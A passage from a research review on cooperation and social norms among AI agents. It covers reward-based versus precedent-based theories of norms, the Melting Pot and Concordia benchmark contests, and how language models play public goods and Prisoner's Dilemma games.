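Hertz and colleagues also use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. People can plan in a small world because they can consider the consequences before they act, but in a large world they must deal with some situations as they arise, so they have to explore. Hertz and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits large worlds, where agents encounter possibilities that nobody could have foreseen. Concordia's game master can also generate surprises, but it draws them from what people have already written.

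Pixel-learning agents are therefore the better choice for studying how cooperation begins, or cooperation that depends on place, timing and skill. Language-model agents are better suited to studying promises, arguments and written rules. When both can address a question, researchers can compare them. The 2024 study *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* does this for simulated economies, comparing multi-agent reinforcement learning with a model built with Concordia. If the two methods agreed, that would be fairly good evidence for the result, because they have different flaws. If they disagreed about a shared pasture, a researcher could stop the language-model agents from talking and see whether the difference disappeared.

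## Norms and sanctions, with and without reward

Some researchers have studied social norms by training agents that take pixels as input, punish one another, and learn from the punishment. Leibo and his co-authors have since proposed a theory that models people as language-model agents and explains norms without reference to reward.

### Regularities, conventions, norms and rules

A regularity is any pattern in what many individuals do, whatever its cause. People open umbrellas in the rain, and each would do so even if nobody else did. A convention is a pattern that people follow because others have followed it. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", though another word would work just as well. Animals may have something similar. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that watch other females mate, come to prefer males of the same colour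 as the ones they saw mating, and so spread a local tradition. The article discusses whether such copying is enough for a norm.

In this report, a norm involves a pattern of behavior and approval of those who keep to it or disapproval of those who depart from it. A rule is a statement of what to do, which people may or may not enforce. Leibo et al. give the example of a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour, where drivers expect one another to do 75 and may honk at anyone slower. The honking supports a norm that conflicts with the posted rule.

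Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Thread sizes for nuts and bolts are only a convention, because manufacturers match them so that the parts fit, not to avoid disapproval. People praise good woodworking, so it is a norm, but it is not a convention, because carpenters make sound joints mainly to keep them from failing.

### Learning to punish and to comply

In the reward-based account, a convention is one of several equilibria, and a norm is a pattern of punishment that reduces the reward for departing from it. If an agent gains 1 by breaking a norm and loses 4 when fined, it does better to comply once it expects to be fined more than a quarter of the time. This doesn't explain why anyone would impose the fine. Punishing takes time and effort, so each agent does better by leaving it to the others, which recreates the free-rider problem.

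*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce and obey a norm. The agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous but caused harm only after a delay. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo received a mark that other agents could see. Those agents gained reward for punishing marked agents and lost reward for punishing unmarked ones. In other populations, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, which they call a "silly rule".

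Agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo. To illustrate why with invented numbers, a poisonous berry might give a reward of 1 immediately and a penalty of 3 a hundred steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty is worth only 1.1 at the moment of eating, so the berry looks almost neutral, and the agent has to separate its effect from everything else that happened in between. A punishment of 3 on the next step is worth 2.97 and follows directly from eating the berry.

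The silly rule improved the group's total reward further, although it deterred agents from eating good food. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice agents got at punishing. If agents at first eat twenty poisonous berries and twenty harmless taboo ones in an episode, the second taboo doubles the opportunities to practise. Punishment works the same way for both offences, so agents learn to enforce the rules sooner. When the researchers probed what individual agents had learned, they found that agents learned to obey after others had learned to punish.

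In an early version of the experiment, the benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning. This timing fits the explanation but limits the case for silly rules, because a population that already enforces rules well gains nothing more from the practice and still gives up the food. A silly rule might remain useful if inexperienced agents kept joining. Replacing a few trained agents with new ones at regular intervals would test this.

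### Learning what the group disapproves of

Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves, but the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2023) have to discover what their group disapproves of. Every agent has access to all the group's sanctioning events, but not to the other agents' rewards or policies. It uses these events to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent is also motivated to punish in line with the classifier's predictions.

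This can turn a slight tendency into a norm. Suppose that in the berry field where agents disagree about colour, they happen to shoot at those who plant red six times out of ten and at those who plant blue four times out of ten. A classifier that outputs the more likely label will mark planting red as disapproved and planting blue as approved. Agents that follow it will shoot at red planters nearly every time and at blue planters hardly ever, and these new events will confirm the labels. Leibo and his co-authors cite the work as a model of this bandwagon effect.

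Norms emerged in groups of these agents, and Vinitsky and colleagues then examined when the norms benefited the group. The bandwagon does not itself favour useful norms, as the red and blue example shows. But these agents still learn more about norms than Wu and Silva's gossiping agents, which judge conduct by fixed criteria.

In both experiments, however, the researchers gave the agents a motive to punish offenders. The results show how norms can form and spread among agents that already have this motive, but not how the motive arises.

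### Norms from precedent

Leibo and his co-authors argue instead that people punish largely because others do. Their theory starts from the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan's definition of convention. A pattern is a convention if people reproduce it, meaning that a different original would have led to a different copy, and do so because of the weight of precedent.

To make this exact, Leibo and his co-authors imagine editing an agent's memory. Let p(a | o, m) be the probability that an agent with memory m takes action a after observing o. Now replace a with another action, a′, in a fraction f of the relevant memories. The agent is sensitive to convention if three things happen:

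1. When all the memories change, a becomes less likely than before.
2. It also becomes less likely than a′.
3. The larger the fraction f, the more likely a′ becomes.

In their example, if all of an agent's memories of "hello" were replaced with memories of "duck duck duck", the agent would start greeting people that way.

They define a sanction by a similar edit. Take a memory in which someone did a, and add that somebody responded with s. If m′ is the edited memory and

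$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m),$$

then the agent is sensitive to s as a negative sanction. For a positive sanction the inequality points the other way. The person who did a need not be the agent itself. Someone who hears a friend call the president's conduct appalling may change their idea of how presidents should behave, even if the president never hears of it.

Leibo et al. call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning across a whole society encourages it or discourages its alternative. A family that scolds members for not washing their hands when they come home has a convention but not a norm, because the pattern does not also apply to strangers.

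They conjecture that a population will tend to keep its norms and that newcomers will adopt them, because each sanction discourages the offence and adds to the precedent for sanctioning it. They prove neither conjecture, and under their formula for joint action a shared pattern can be fragile. If twenty people each perform their part with probability 0.95, all twenty do so only 36 per cent of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 82 per cent. Patterns that need everyone's participation require very reliable individuals, whereas a norm against littering can survive even if many onlookers say nothing.

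### Norms in the context and norms in the weights

Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, have a standard wording, while implicit norms do not, though people largely agree about what breaks them. For example, people notice when someone stands too close in conversation, but few could state exactly what the right distance is.

In the theory, an agent retrieves the words of an explicit norm from memory into its current context, where they influence the next action like any other text. An implicit norm is part of the network's weights, so the agent follows it without retrieving anything. An explicit norm can become implicit with practice, because the theory assumes that agents occasionally train their network on what they have retrieved and done. After this training, deleting the stored sentence would no longer end the behaviour, as it would have before.

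Leibo and his co-authors expect implicit norms to prevail in private when they conflict with explicit ones. They cite Jonathan Haidt's experiments on moral dumbfounding, in which people condemned acts such as eating one's own dead pet dog and continued to condemn them after running out of reasons. In public, a law can override an implicit norm because breaking the law has consequences, and people who obey it long enough may come to endorse it.

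The distinction combines the question of whether people can state a norm with the separate question of where an agent stores it. A language model, for example, stores the ban on theft in its weights and can also state it. Leibo and his co-authors accept that many norms have both kinds of support. If so, the ability to state a norm is poor evidence of how it works, and the deletion test provides better evidence.

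Many implicit norms belong to what Walzer calls thick morality, which includes local detail. Walzer rejects the view that thin morality is a shared foundation with local customs built on top. Leibo and his co-authors agree with him that people feel a breach of a local custom as strongly as a breach of a shared principle. They cite a bloody conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than conform.

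The claim that people don't feel the difference is open to doubt. Philosophers and psychologists often treat moral norms as unconditional and social norms as dependent on what others do or approve of, a distinction that *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* discusses. Leibo and his co-authors reply that people experience a norm as unconditional when they have absorbed it thoroughly. If so, a dress code learned in infancy should feel more binding than a ban on some harm learned last year. Experimenters could test this by asking people whether breaking each rule would still be wrong if everyone approved.

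### The duties of an office one has never held

In his talk at MIT, Leibo used the presidency to show how his theory differs from reinforcement learning. New presidents already have some idea of what a president should do, because they have heard others praise and criticise earlier ones. They don't have to learn each duty by breaking it and suffering for it.

In a hypothetical variant of Clean Up, one agent at a time serves as river warden, recognisable by its colour, and the others fine any warden that eats apples before cleaning. An agent that has never been warden sees fifty such fines and then becomes warden.

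An independent learner has lost no reward in these fifty cases and has learned from its own reward that apples are good, so it will probably eat first and change its behaviour only after being fined several times. An agent of the kind Vinitsky and colleagues built has learned from the public events that the group disapproves of a warden who eats first. But it is specially motivated to punish as the group does, not to comply. It might fine a negligent warden on its first day as a bystander and still neglect the river when it first becomes warden itself.

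A language-model agent whose memory contains the fines can comply immediately. If it asks what a warden does in this situation, it can infer from the fines that a warden cleans first. It could also learn the duty from one remark, without seeing any fines. The agent would fail to comply if the program didn't retrieve the relevant memories, or if the model had learned from its training text that officials usually neglect their duties.

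So the case is evidence against independent learning as a model of norms, but not against every theory based on reward. A designer could penalize Vinitsky and colleagues' agents for doing what their classifier labels as disapproved, and they too might comply from the first day. The reward account would still explain the new warden's cleaning as a way to avoid a penalty, external or internal, while on the other account the warden cleans because that is what wardens do. Their predictions could differ on the warden's last day, when nobody can impose a fine any more, but only if the reward account leaves out the internal penalty.

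### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether populations of language models form conventions without anyone directing them. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked a name, such as a letter, from a common list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, then saw each other's choices. An agent's prompt contained only its own recent rounds and didn't mention that it belonged to a population. The populations had between 24 and 200 agents, and the models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 and 2024.

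A single name came to dominate, although each agent could see only its own partners. Some names also won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Such a bias could develop if, for example, agents choose A and B equally often at first but pick A six times out of ten after a mismatch. A then appears more often in other agents' memories, and the small difference grows as they interact. Testing each agent only before its first round would not reveal this bias.

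The researchers also introduced committed agents that always used an alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched. The number needed depended on the model and the name already in use, whereas a human experiment that Leibo and his co-authors cite found a tipping point at around 25 per cent.

These results fit a theory based on precedent, since each agent's record of past rounds is the only information it has about its partners. They fit the reward account equally well, because the prompt offers points for matching and following precedent is the best way to earn them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving an agent a history in which nine of ten partners chose A, then telling it that the next partner will choose B. An agent that acts to earn points should choose B, while one that continues the pattern will choose A.

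The experiment also concerns conventions rather than norms. The agents lose points when they fail to match, but no agent disapproves of another's choice. Letting the agents comment on rounds they only watched would show whether they also develop a shared pattern of sanctioning.

### Predictions that could separate the accounts

To support their claim that the two approaches are equivalent, Leibo and his co-authors argue that one can write "the goal is to maximise r" into the context, and a sufficiently powerful network will then choose the action most likely to do so. They argue that their approach is simpler because both need a network with social common sense, but theirs does not need a reward function.

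This argument is convincing for a simulated village with funerals and family quarrels, where nobody knows how to write the reward function, but weak for Köster and colleagues' berry pickers, which learned their norms with small networks that started without common sense. The berry pickers' reward function is a few lines of code, and a pretrained language model would be a far more complicated assumption.

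Reward theories have more trouble explaining preferences that follow from behaviour. Leibo and his co-authors quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the reverse. Precedent and sanctions could explain this, but so could familiarity. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected, and are friendlier or less friendly as a result. Much enforcement could then come from simple feelings of pleasure and discomfort. Behaviour that is common but widely condemned, such as littering in some cities, would help distinguish these explanations. Familiarity alone should make onlookers more tolerant of it, while constant criticism should keep them disapproving.

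Human experiments can also separate the effect of a fine from the effect of the message it sends. *Punish and Voice* compared groups playing a public goods game with punishment, with messages, and with sanctions that combined the two, and concluded that punishment promotes cooperation when it also signals a norm. A model in which people respond only to the fine can't explain that result. However, the agents in the paper's simulation responded to both payoffs and norms, so the finding supports adding norms to a reward model at least as much as removing reward.

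The theory's boldest prediction is that implicit norms prevail in private and explicit ones in public when enforcement is likely. One could test this by training a language model on many examples of a made-up greeting, putting a rule that requires a different greeting in its prompt, and varying whether anyone is watching. Developers train many models to follow instructions, so such a model might follow the prompt whether or not it is watched. That result would show that the model is a poor stand-in for people, but it would not refute the theory as an account of how people behave.

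### How to recognise a sanction

A theory is circular if it explains compliance by sanctions and identifies sanctions by the compliance they produce. The formal definition of a sanction is nearly circular in this way, because it requires only that adding a response to memory makes an action less likely. Under this definition, a friend's remark that a bridge is unsafe would count as a sanction, even though it expresses no disapproval.

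Leibo and his co-authors avoid this by also requiring that a sanction convey social approval or disapproval. The signals that convey it vary between cultures. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones. A definition based on effect would not count the early warnings as sanctions for her, whereas one based on meaning would count them as failed sanctions.

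The second reading is more useful because researchers can apply it before they know the outcome. According to Leibo and his co-authors, members of a society usually agree on what counts as disapproval, even when they disagree about whether the target deserves it. A researcher could therefore ask people with no stake in a dispute to label the sanctions in one set of recordings, then use the labels to predict behaviour in another set.

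Mathew and Boyd's study of the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya, shows how to separate disapproval of an offence from annoyance at a bad result. They told people stories about warriors who contributed little in a raid, some from cowardice and others from lack of skill. Leibo et al. report that listeners were significantly more willing to punish the cowards.

Among learning agents, an attack made for gain can be hard to tell from a sanction. In Commons Harvest, agents learned to fire a beam at rivals because this left more apples for themselves. A classifier trained on those shots might label standing near an apple as behaviour the group disapproves of. The game's code fixes the beam's effect, but whether a shot is a sanction or an attack depends on why the agent fired. Researchers could check by letting agents shoot when they have nothing to gain and recording which behaviours still get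 an agent shot.

### Bad norms

In the theory, behaviour can be appropriate without being good. Leibo and his co-authors point out that societies once considered slavery appropriate, and that present norms lead women to take on more of the unrewarding tasks at work. They reject any standard that claims to judge norms from outside every culture.

Leibo and his co-authors can explain how people come to oppose a norm, but they can't show that the opponents are right. Laws can change quickly, and people who privately dislike a norm may abandon it together once they discover how many others dislike it too. But the same mechanisms can spread a worse norm. Leibo and his co-authors appeal to collective flourishing, which would allow them to call a norm harmful, but they would then have to decide whose flourishing counts, since even a slave-owning society can have stable institutions and little open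 conflict.

Reward-based work makes this choice explicit. Köster and colleagues could measure how a taboo affected total reward because they had specified what each agent gains and loses. The same data could be used to check how the worst-off agent fared. But the researcher still chooses the rewards and which agents to include, so the method makes a moral judgement easier to inspect but doesn't justify it.

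*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a machine meant to follow norms, if trained on a body of text such as children's stories, may absorb norms that people have since abandoned and help keep them alive. On Leibo's account, such norms would be implicit and hard to remove by argument. A designer could put a newer rule in the prompt, but would also have to test how the system behaves when the rule is missing or doesn't clearly apply.

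## Cooperation with partners never met before

In the pixel-game experiments described so far, researchers mostly measured cooperation among agents that had trained together, but agents outside a laboratory will often meet strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Either way, the cars have to cope with human drivers and rival makers' cars.

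### Why agents trained together fail with others

In self-play, an agent learns to correct only the mistakes that its training partners expose. Suppose agents meet in a narrow corridor and earn 1 each if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they collide. If one group settles on left and another on right, both get perfect training scores, but an agent from the first group will collide with an agent from the second every time. With k equally good conventions, two groups trained separately agree only one time in k.

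Researchers call this overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training data. It can also make an agent exploitable. An agent trained only with cooperators never loses anything by trusting them, so it has no incentive to learn how to respond to a defector.

Two other problems can also make agents do badly with strangers. In Clean Up, selfish learners in the 2021 study did no better than agents that moved at random. They had never learned to cooperate with anyone, including strangers. In Collaborative Cooking, players prepare dishes together and their interests largely coincide, but no agent learned to do it, even with familiar partners. The corridor agents have solved both problems within their own group and fail only when the partner changes. Comparing an agent's score with familiar partners to its score with strangers shows whether it has this third problem.

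Training agents with more varied partners is an obvious remedy for poor cooperation with new ones, and it also helped learners discover reciprocity in experiments by Weis and colleagues. Researchers still need to test the agents with partners from outside the training group to find out whether the remedy worked.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, supplies such partners. A test has five parts:

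1. **The game.** Melting Pot's designers call it the substrate, meaning the map, the objects and the rules. Researchers may train their agents in it for as long as they like and by any method.
2. **The background population.** The designers prepare a fixed set of co-players, called bots, which the agents under test never meet in training. They train the bots by rewarding particular events, such as cleaning, and sometimes link several trained behaviours with a short script.
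3. **The agents under test.** The test program draws these agents independently from the trained population, so a researcher can't reserve one place for a specialist.
4. **The scenario.** Agents and bots play the game together. In resident mode the agents under test are the majority, and in visitor mode the bots are. Nobody's weights change during the test.
5. **The score.** This is the average total reward of the agents under test, leaving out the bots.

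To compare scenarios, the designers rescale the average reward R:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

The low value usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the high value from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. If three visitors collect 120, 90 and 30 apples, their average is 80, which gives a score of 0.5 if the low value is 20 and the high value is 140.

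The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 games and more than 80 scenarios. It also included a test in which copies of a single policy control every player, which exposes agents that leave some necessary job to others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to over 50 games and 250 scenarios.

### One scenario in Clean Up

In one resident-mode scenario from version 2.0, six agents under test share the river with one bot. The bot cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning, but it doesn't help an agent that cleans alone. If all six agents only eat apples, the bot does the same and the apples stop growing. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time, so according to Agapiou and colleagues the best results come when one agent stays in the river beside the bot and the others eat.

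A group with a fixed division of labour could easily fail here. Suppose a researcher trained seven agents, two that always clean and five that always eat. In version 2.0, the test program can draw the same agent more than once. With six places to fill, it would draw fewer than two cleaners about 45 per cent of the time, and the bot would then never start. Agents do better if each can clean or eat depending on what the others are doing.

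The best behaviour also depends on the bots. In another scenario, three visitors join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The visitors do best by eating all the time, which also maximises the total reward. In a third scenario, four agents play with three bots that never clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four agents should clean together, to produce more apples than the bots can eat before the agents return.

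### Results from 2021 to 2023

In the first evaluation, Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version whose agents shared their rewards. On average, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than the selfish ones did. In Stag Hunt, for example, two of the algorithms did about equally well in training with and without sharing, but the prosocial agents were closer to random play in the tests because defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, sharing rewards helped agents learn to cooperate, and only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

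The bots generally earned more alongside prosocial agents. In Chicken, the bots' rewards rose greatly but became slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit.

When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the evaluation in 2022, the algorithm that had ranked last of the three ranked first. They think it benefited mainly from a new component that rescales rewards during learning. Such a change could improve an agent's play without teaching it anything about partners. Prosocial agents again scored lower on average but did best in several games, including Clean Up and, this time, Stag Hunt. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored every trained agent. The bots there were competent cooks, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered.

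The rescaled scores could also be misleading. In Coins, none of the tested algorithms learned to cooperate, but all scored well because the random agent did so badly. In a hypothetical case where the random agent earned −100 and the best agent earned 5, an agent that earned 0 would score 0.95.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023 with four games: Clean Up, the berry field where groups prefer different colours, a Prisoner's Dilemma arena and a game about claiming territory. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

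The winning entry used no learning. Its makers wrote separate rules for each game, including a pathfinding algorithm and a way to tell the team's own agents from the bots. They could watch the policies play, find a weakness and correct it by hand.

Teams with high scores often left the bots badly off, especially teams with hand-written policies. In one episode of the territory game, two agents under test eliminated the only bot and then shared the land peacefully. This helped their score because the bot's reward didn't count toward it. The top two teams also ranked highest because of a few games and did very poorly in others.

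The held-out scenarios were more familiar than the name suggests. In a ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their entries, although they had no access to the bots. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones too closely. Several teams improved on the baselines, but the results are weaker evidence that their agents could cooperate with strangers in general.

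### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran the next contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, with language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Entrants built agents for Concordia, in which a game master narrates what happens when characters act. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams could change only the program around it.

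The contest had five types of scenario:

- **Pub coordination:** friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate the price of fruit over several rounds.
- **Labour action:** workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but those who keep working earn money in the meantime.
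- **State formation:** the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and need their own villagers to support it.
- **Reality show:** contestants talk, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios. For the final evaluation, the organisers changed the time, the place and the number of players, and brought in co-players the entrants had not seen. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agent played most of the characters in some scenarios and a minority in others.

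A language model helped score each character's outcome. Scores from a fruit market and a strike are hard to compare, so Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo, a chess rating system based on who does better in each comparison. On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the time. The five highest-rated entries then played one another and a baseline agent from the organisers.

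Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Having different partners in the final changed the ranking substantially. The entry that led the first round chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents. In the final, its Elo rating was the lowest of the six, below even the baseline, though three other ranking methods placed it fourth. The winner had been fourth in the first round. Its program instructed the model to look for common ground among the other characters while still considering its own expected profit.

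### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents scored between ten and twenty percentage points lower on scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour (norm enforcement). In a further analysis, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at norm enforcement.

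The labels make these abilities hard to isolate. In the published descriptions, four of the five scenario types, all but haggling, require persuasion. Low "persuasion" scores may partly reflect other things that make organising a strike harder than selling fruit. The norm enforcement label applies only to the labour and reality-show scenarios. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same strike, one in which the other workers are undecided and one in which they have already agreed to walk out. If agents do much worse in the first version, the need for persuasion is the likely cause.

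The model, Gemma 2, was another limitation. It sometimes produced no meaningful output, and participants often saw agents say one thing and do another. It is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Rerunning the submitted programs with a newer model would show which weaknesses remain. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests that people who write prompts can overfit much as learning agents do.

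### What the two tests can show

| | Melting Pot contest, 2023 | Concordia contest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What entrants could design | The whole policy | The program around a fixed language model |
| What agents perceive and do | See images and make small movements | Read and write text |
| Held-out scenarios | 51 | 14 |
| What changed in the final test | The partners | The partners and details of the setting |
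| Final ranking | Average reward of the agents under test | Elo ratings |

Melting Pot gives better evidence than Concordia about the effect of unfamiliar partners, because its agents already know the game. If their scores fall, the new co-players are the likely reason. In Concordia the setting changes as well, so an agent may do worse because it has misunderstood the new setting. However, only Concordia lets agents talk.

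Agents that had never met in Concordia may also have been more alike than strangers would normally be, because all the submitted agents shared one model. This may have made agreement easier. Running half the characters on a second model would measure the effect.

Researchers still use the older games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, a 2025 paper on adapting to other agents, trains its learners in six of them, including Clean Up and Stag Hunt.

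### Social skill or general skill

An agent can score well with strangers because it handles people well or because it is simply good at finding apples. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate the two in the results of the 2023 contest. They used labels for seven social demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. For each entry they estimated a probability θ_j of meeting demand j, and a base chance ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score in scenario i is the product over all seven:

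$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big]$$

Here δ_ij is 1 if scenario i makes demand j and 0 otherwise. High-scoring entries had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in situations where cooperation didn't matter.

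This is good evidence that the contest score measured more than social ability, but weaker evidence of how the leaders won. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the formula raises the base chance ρ to the seventh power, so a ρ of 0.95 gives 0.70 and a ρ of 0.90 gives 0.48. Any general advantage, such as better navigation, would raise ρ. The estimates of individual abilities are also uncertain because some of the demands occur in only a few scenarios.

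It would help to also report each agent's score with familiar partners. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 with its own group and 0.5 with strangers, while another scores 0.6 and 0.55. The first has more general skill, but its score drops much more when its partners change. The drop alone isn't enough to judge an agent, since one that fails with everyone shows no drop.

### Whose society the bots represent

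A test's designers decide which strangers an agent will meet. In Clean Up they chose altruists, free-riders and reciprocators with particular thresholds, and these choices also determined what counts as good behaviour for a visitor. A visitor who lets altruists do all the cleaning scores highly, though many people in the altruists' place would resent it. For Concordia, the organisers modelled co-players on what they considered common human patterns, such as naive altruism and stubbornness, and classified strategies as cooperative or uncooperative beforehand.

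Every test has to use some set of partners, and its results are useful only for the kinds of partner included. Letting entries play one another, as in Axelrod's tournaments and the Concordia final, reduces the designers' influence, but the partners then reflect what entrants thought would win. Testing agents with people from several societies would provide a more independent check. If agents that rank highly among bots also rank highly among people, the designers' choices probably didn't distort the rankings much.

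### High returns without cooperation

Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their contest score measured only how well the tested agents did for themselves. For example, if three tested agents earned 100 each while four bots earned 20 each, the total would be 380. If three other tested agents earned 80 each and the bots earned 70 each, the total would be 520, but the contest would rank the first three agents higher.

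Agapiou and colleagues left out the bots' rewards because Melting Pot includes games of pure conflict, where all the rewards add up to zero and a total would be useless. They recommend the bots' average reward as a secondary measure, and Trivedi and colleagues came to the same view after the contest. Both the agent's own reward and the bots' reward are needed, because an agent that gives everything away can produce high rewards for its partners while earning nothing itself.

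Smith and colleagues tried to solve the problem through their choice of scenarios. In their ideal version of the test, an agent's score is the share of the population that plays jointly cooperative strategies. In the contest itself, they scored individual outcomes, assuming that an agent could do well in these scenarios only by finding mutual gains. That assumption is reasonable for a strike that fails without enough strikers. It is weaker for haggling, where both merchants gain from a sale but the harder bargainer gains more. Some participants also complained that the Elo ratings didn't always match their idea of cooperation.

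## How pretrained models behave in dilemmas set in text

Agents in the Concordia contest had to bargain, persuade and make sense of a new setting all at once, so a low score could have several causes. Researchers have also tested language models in much simpler games, where a prompt states the payoffs and the model only has to name a move. They usually report a cooperation rate, the share of cooperative moves, but very different agents can have the same rate.

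Suppose three agents each play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy of themselves and cooperate in every round. The first is disposed to cooperate whatever the payoffs are and whatever its partner does. The second plays tit-for-tat. The third uses the record of play to work out how its partner responds, and adapts. Ten rounds with a partner that always defects would distinguish the first agent from the second, because the first would cooperate ten times and the second only once. A partner that always cooperates would reveal the third agent if it is playing for points and discovers that defection goes unpunished, since it would then defect.

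A language model with frozen weights chooses moves by a fixed rule, so it can adapt only in the sense that this rule responds well to a long record of earlier play.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity by scoring the reasons models write down and the messages they send, as well as their moves, because an agent may cooperate for several rounds in order to exploit its partner's trust later. Another language model does most of this scoring. A suspicious reason is a useful warning, but it may not be what produced the move, so a stronger test is to change the partner or the payoffs and see how the model's moves change.

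### Early studies

Akata and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a range of two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by its partner. When the players preferred different meeting points, it failed to alternate between them. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

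*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which a group of agents harvests a shared resource, such as a fishery, and discusses how much to take. All but the most powerful models ruined the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game, in which an agent can give up points so that another gains more than the donor loses. Agents could see how others had recently behaved, and the strategies of the best scorers passed to the next generation. Over the generations, societies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which outscored those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

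Newer models have replaced all of these. The early results are still useful, mainly because they show that language models don't all play the same way.

### Free-riding when nobody states a goal

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents in that pool. With all seven in one pool, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

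Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, members had another 20 tokens to spend on one another. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took three away. If members kept all these extra tokens, each would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
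|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, are in the lower half of the table, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if everyone had kept all their tokens. Punishment probably explains part of this, since each punishment destroys four tokens in total. The non-reasoning models mostly rewarded one another instead, whereas people in the experiment that Piedrahita and colleagues adapted punished more than they rewarded.

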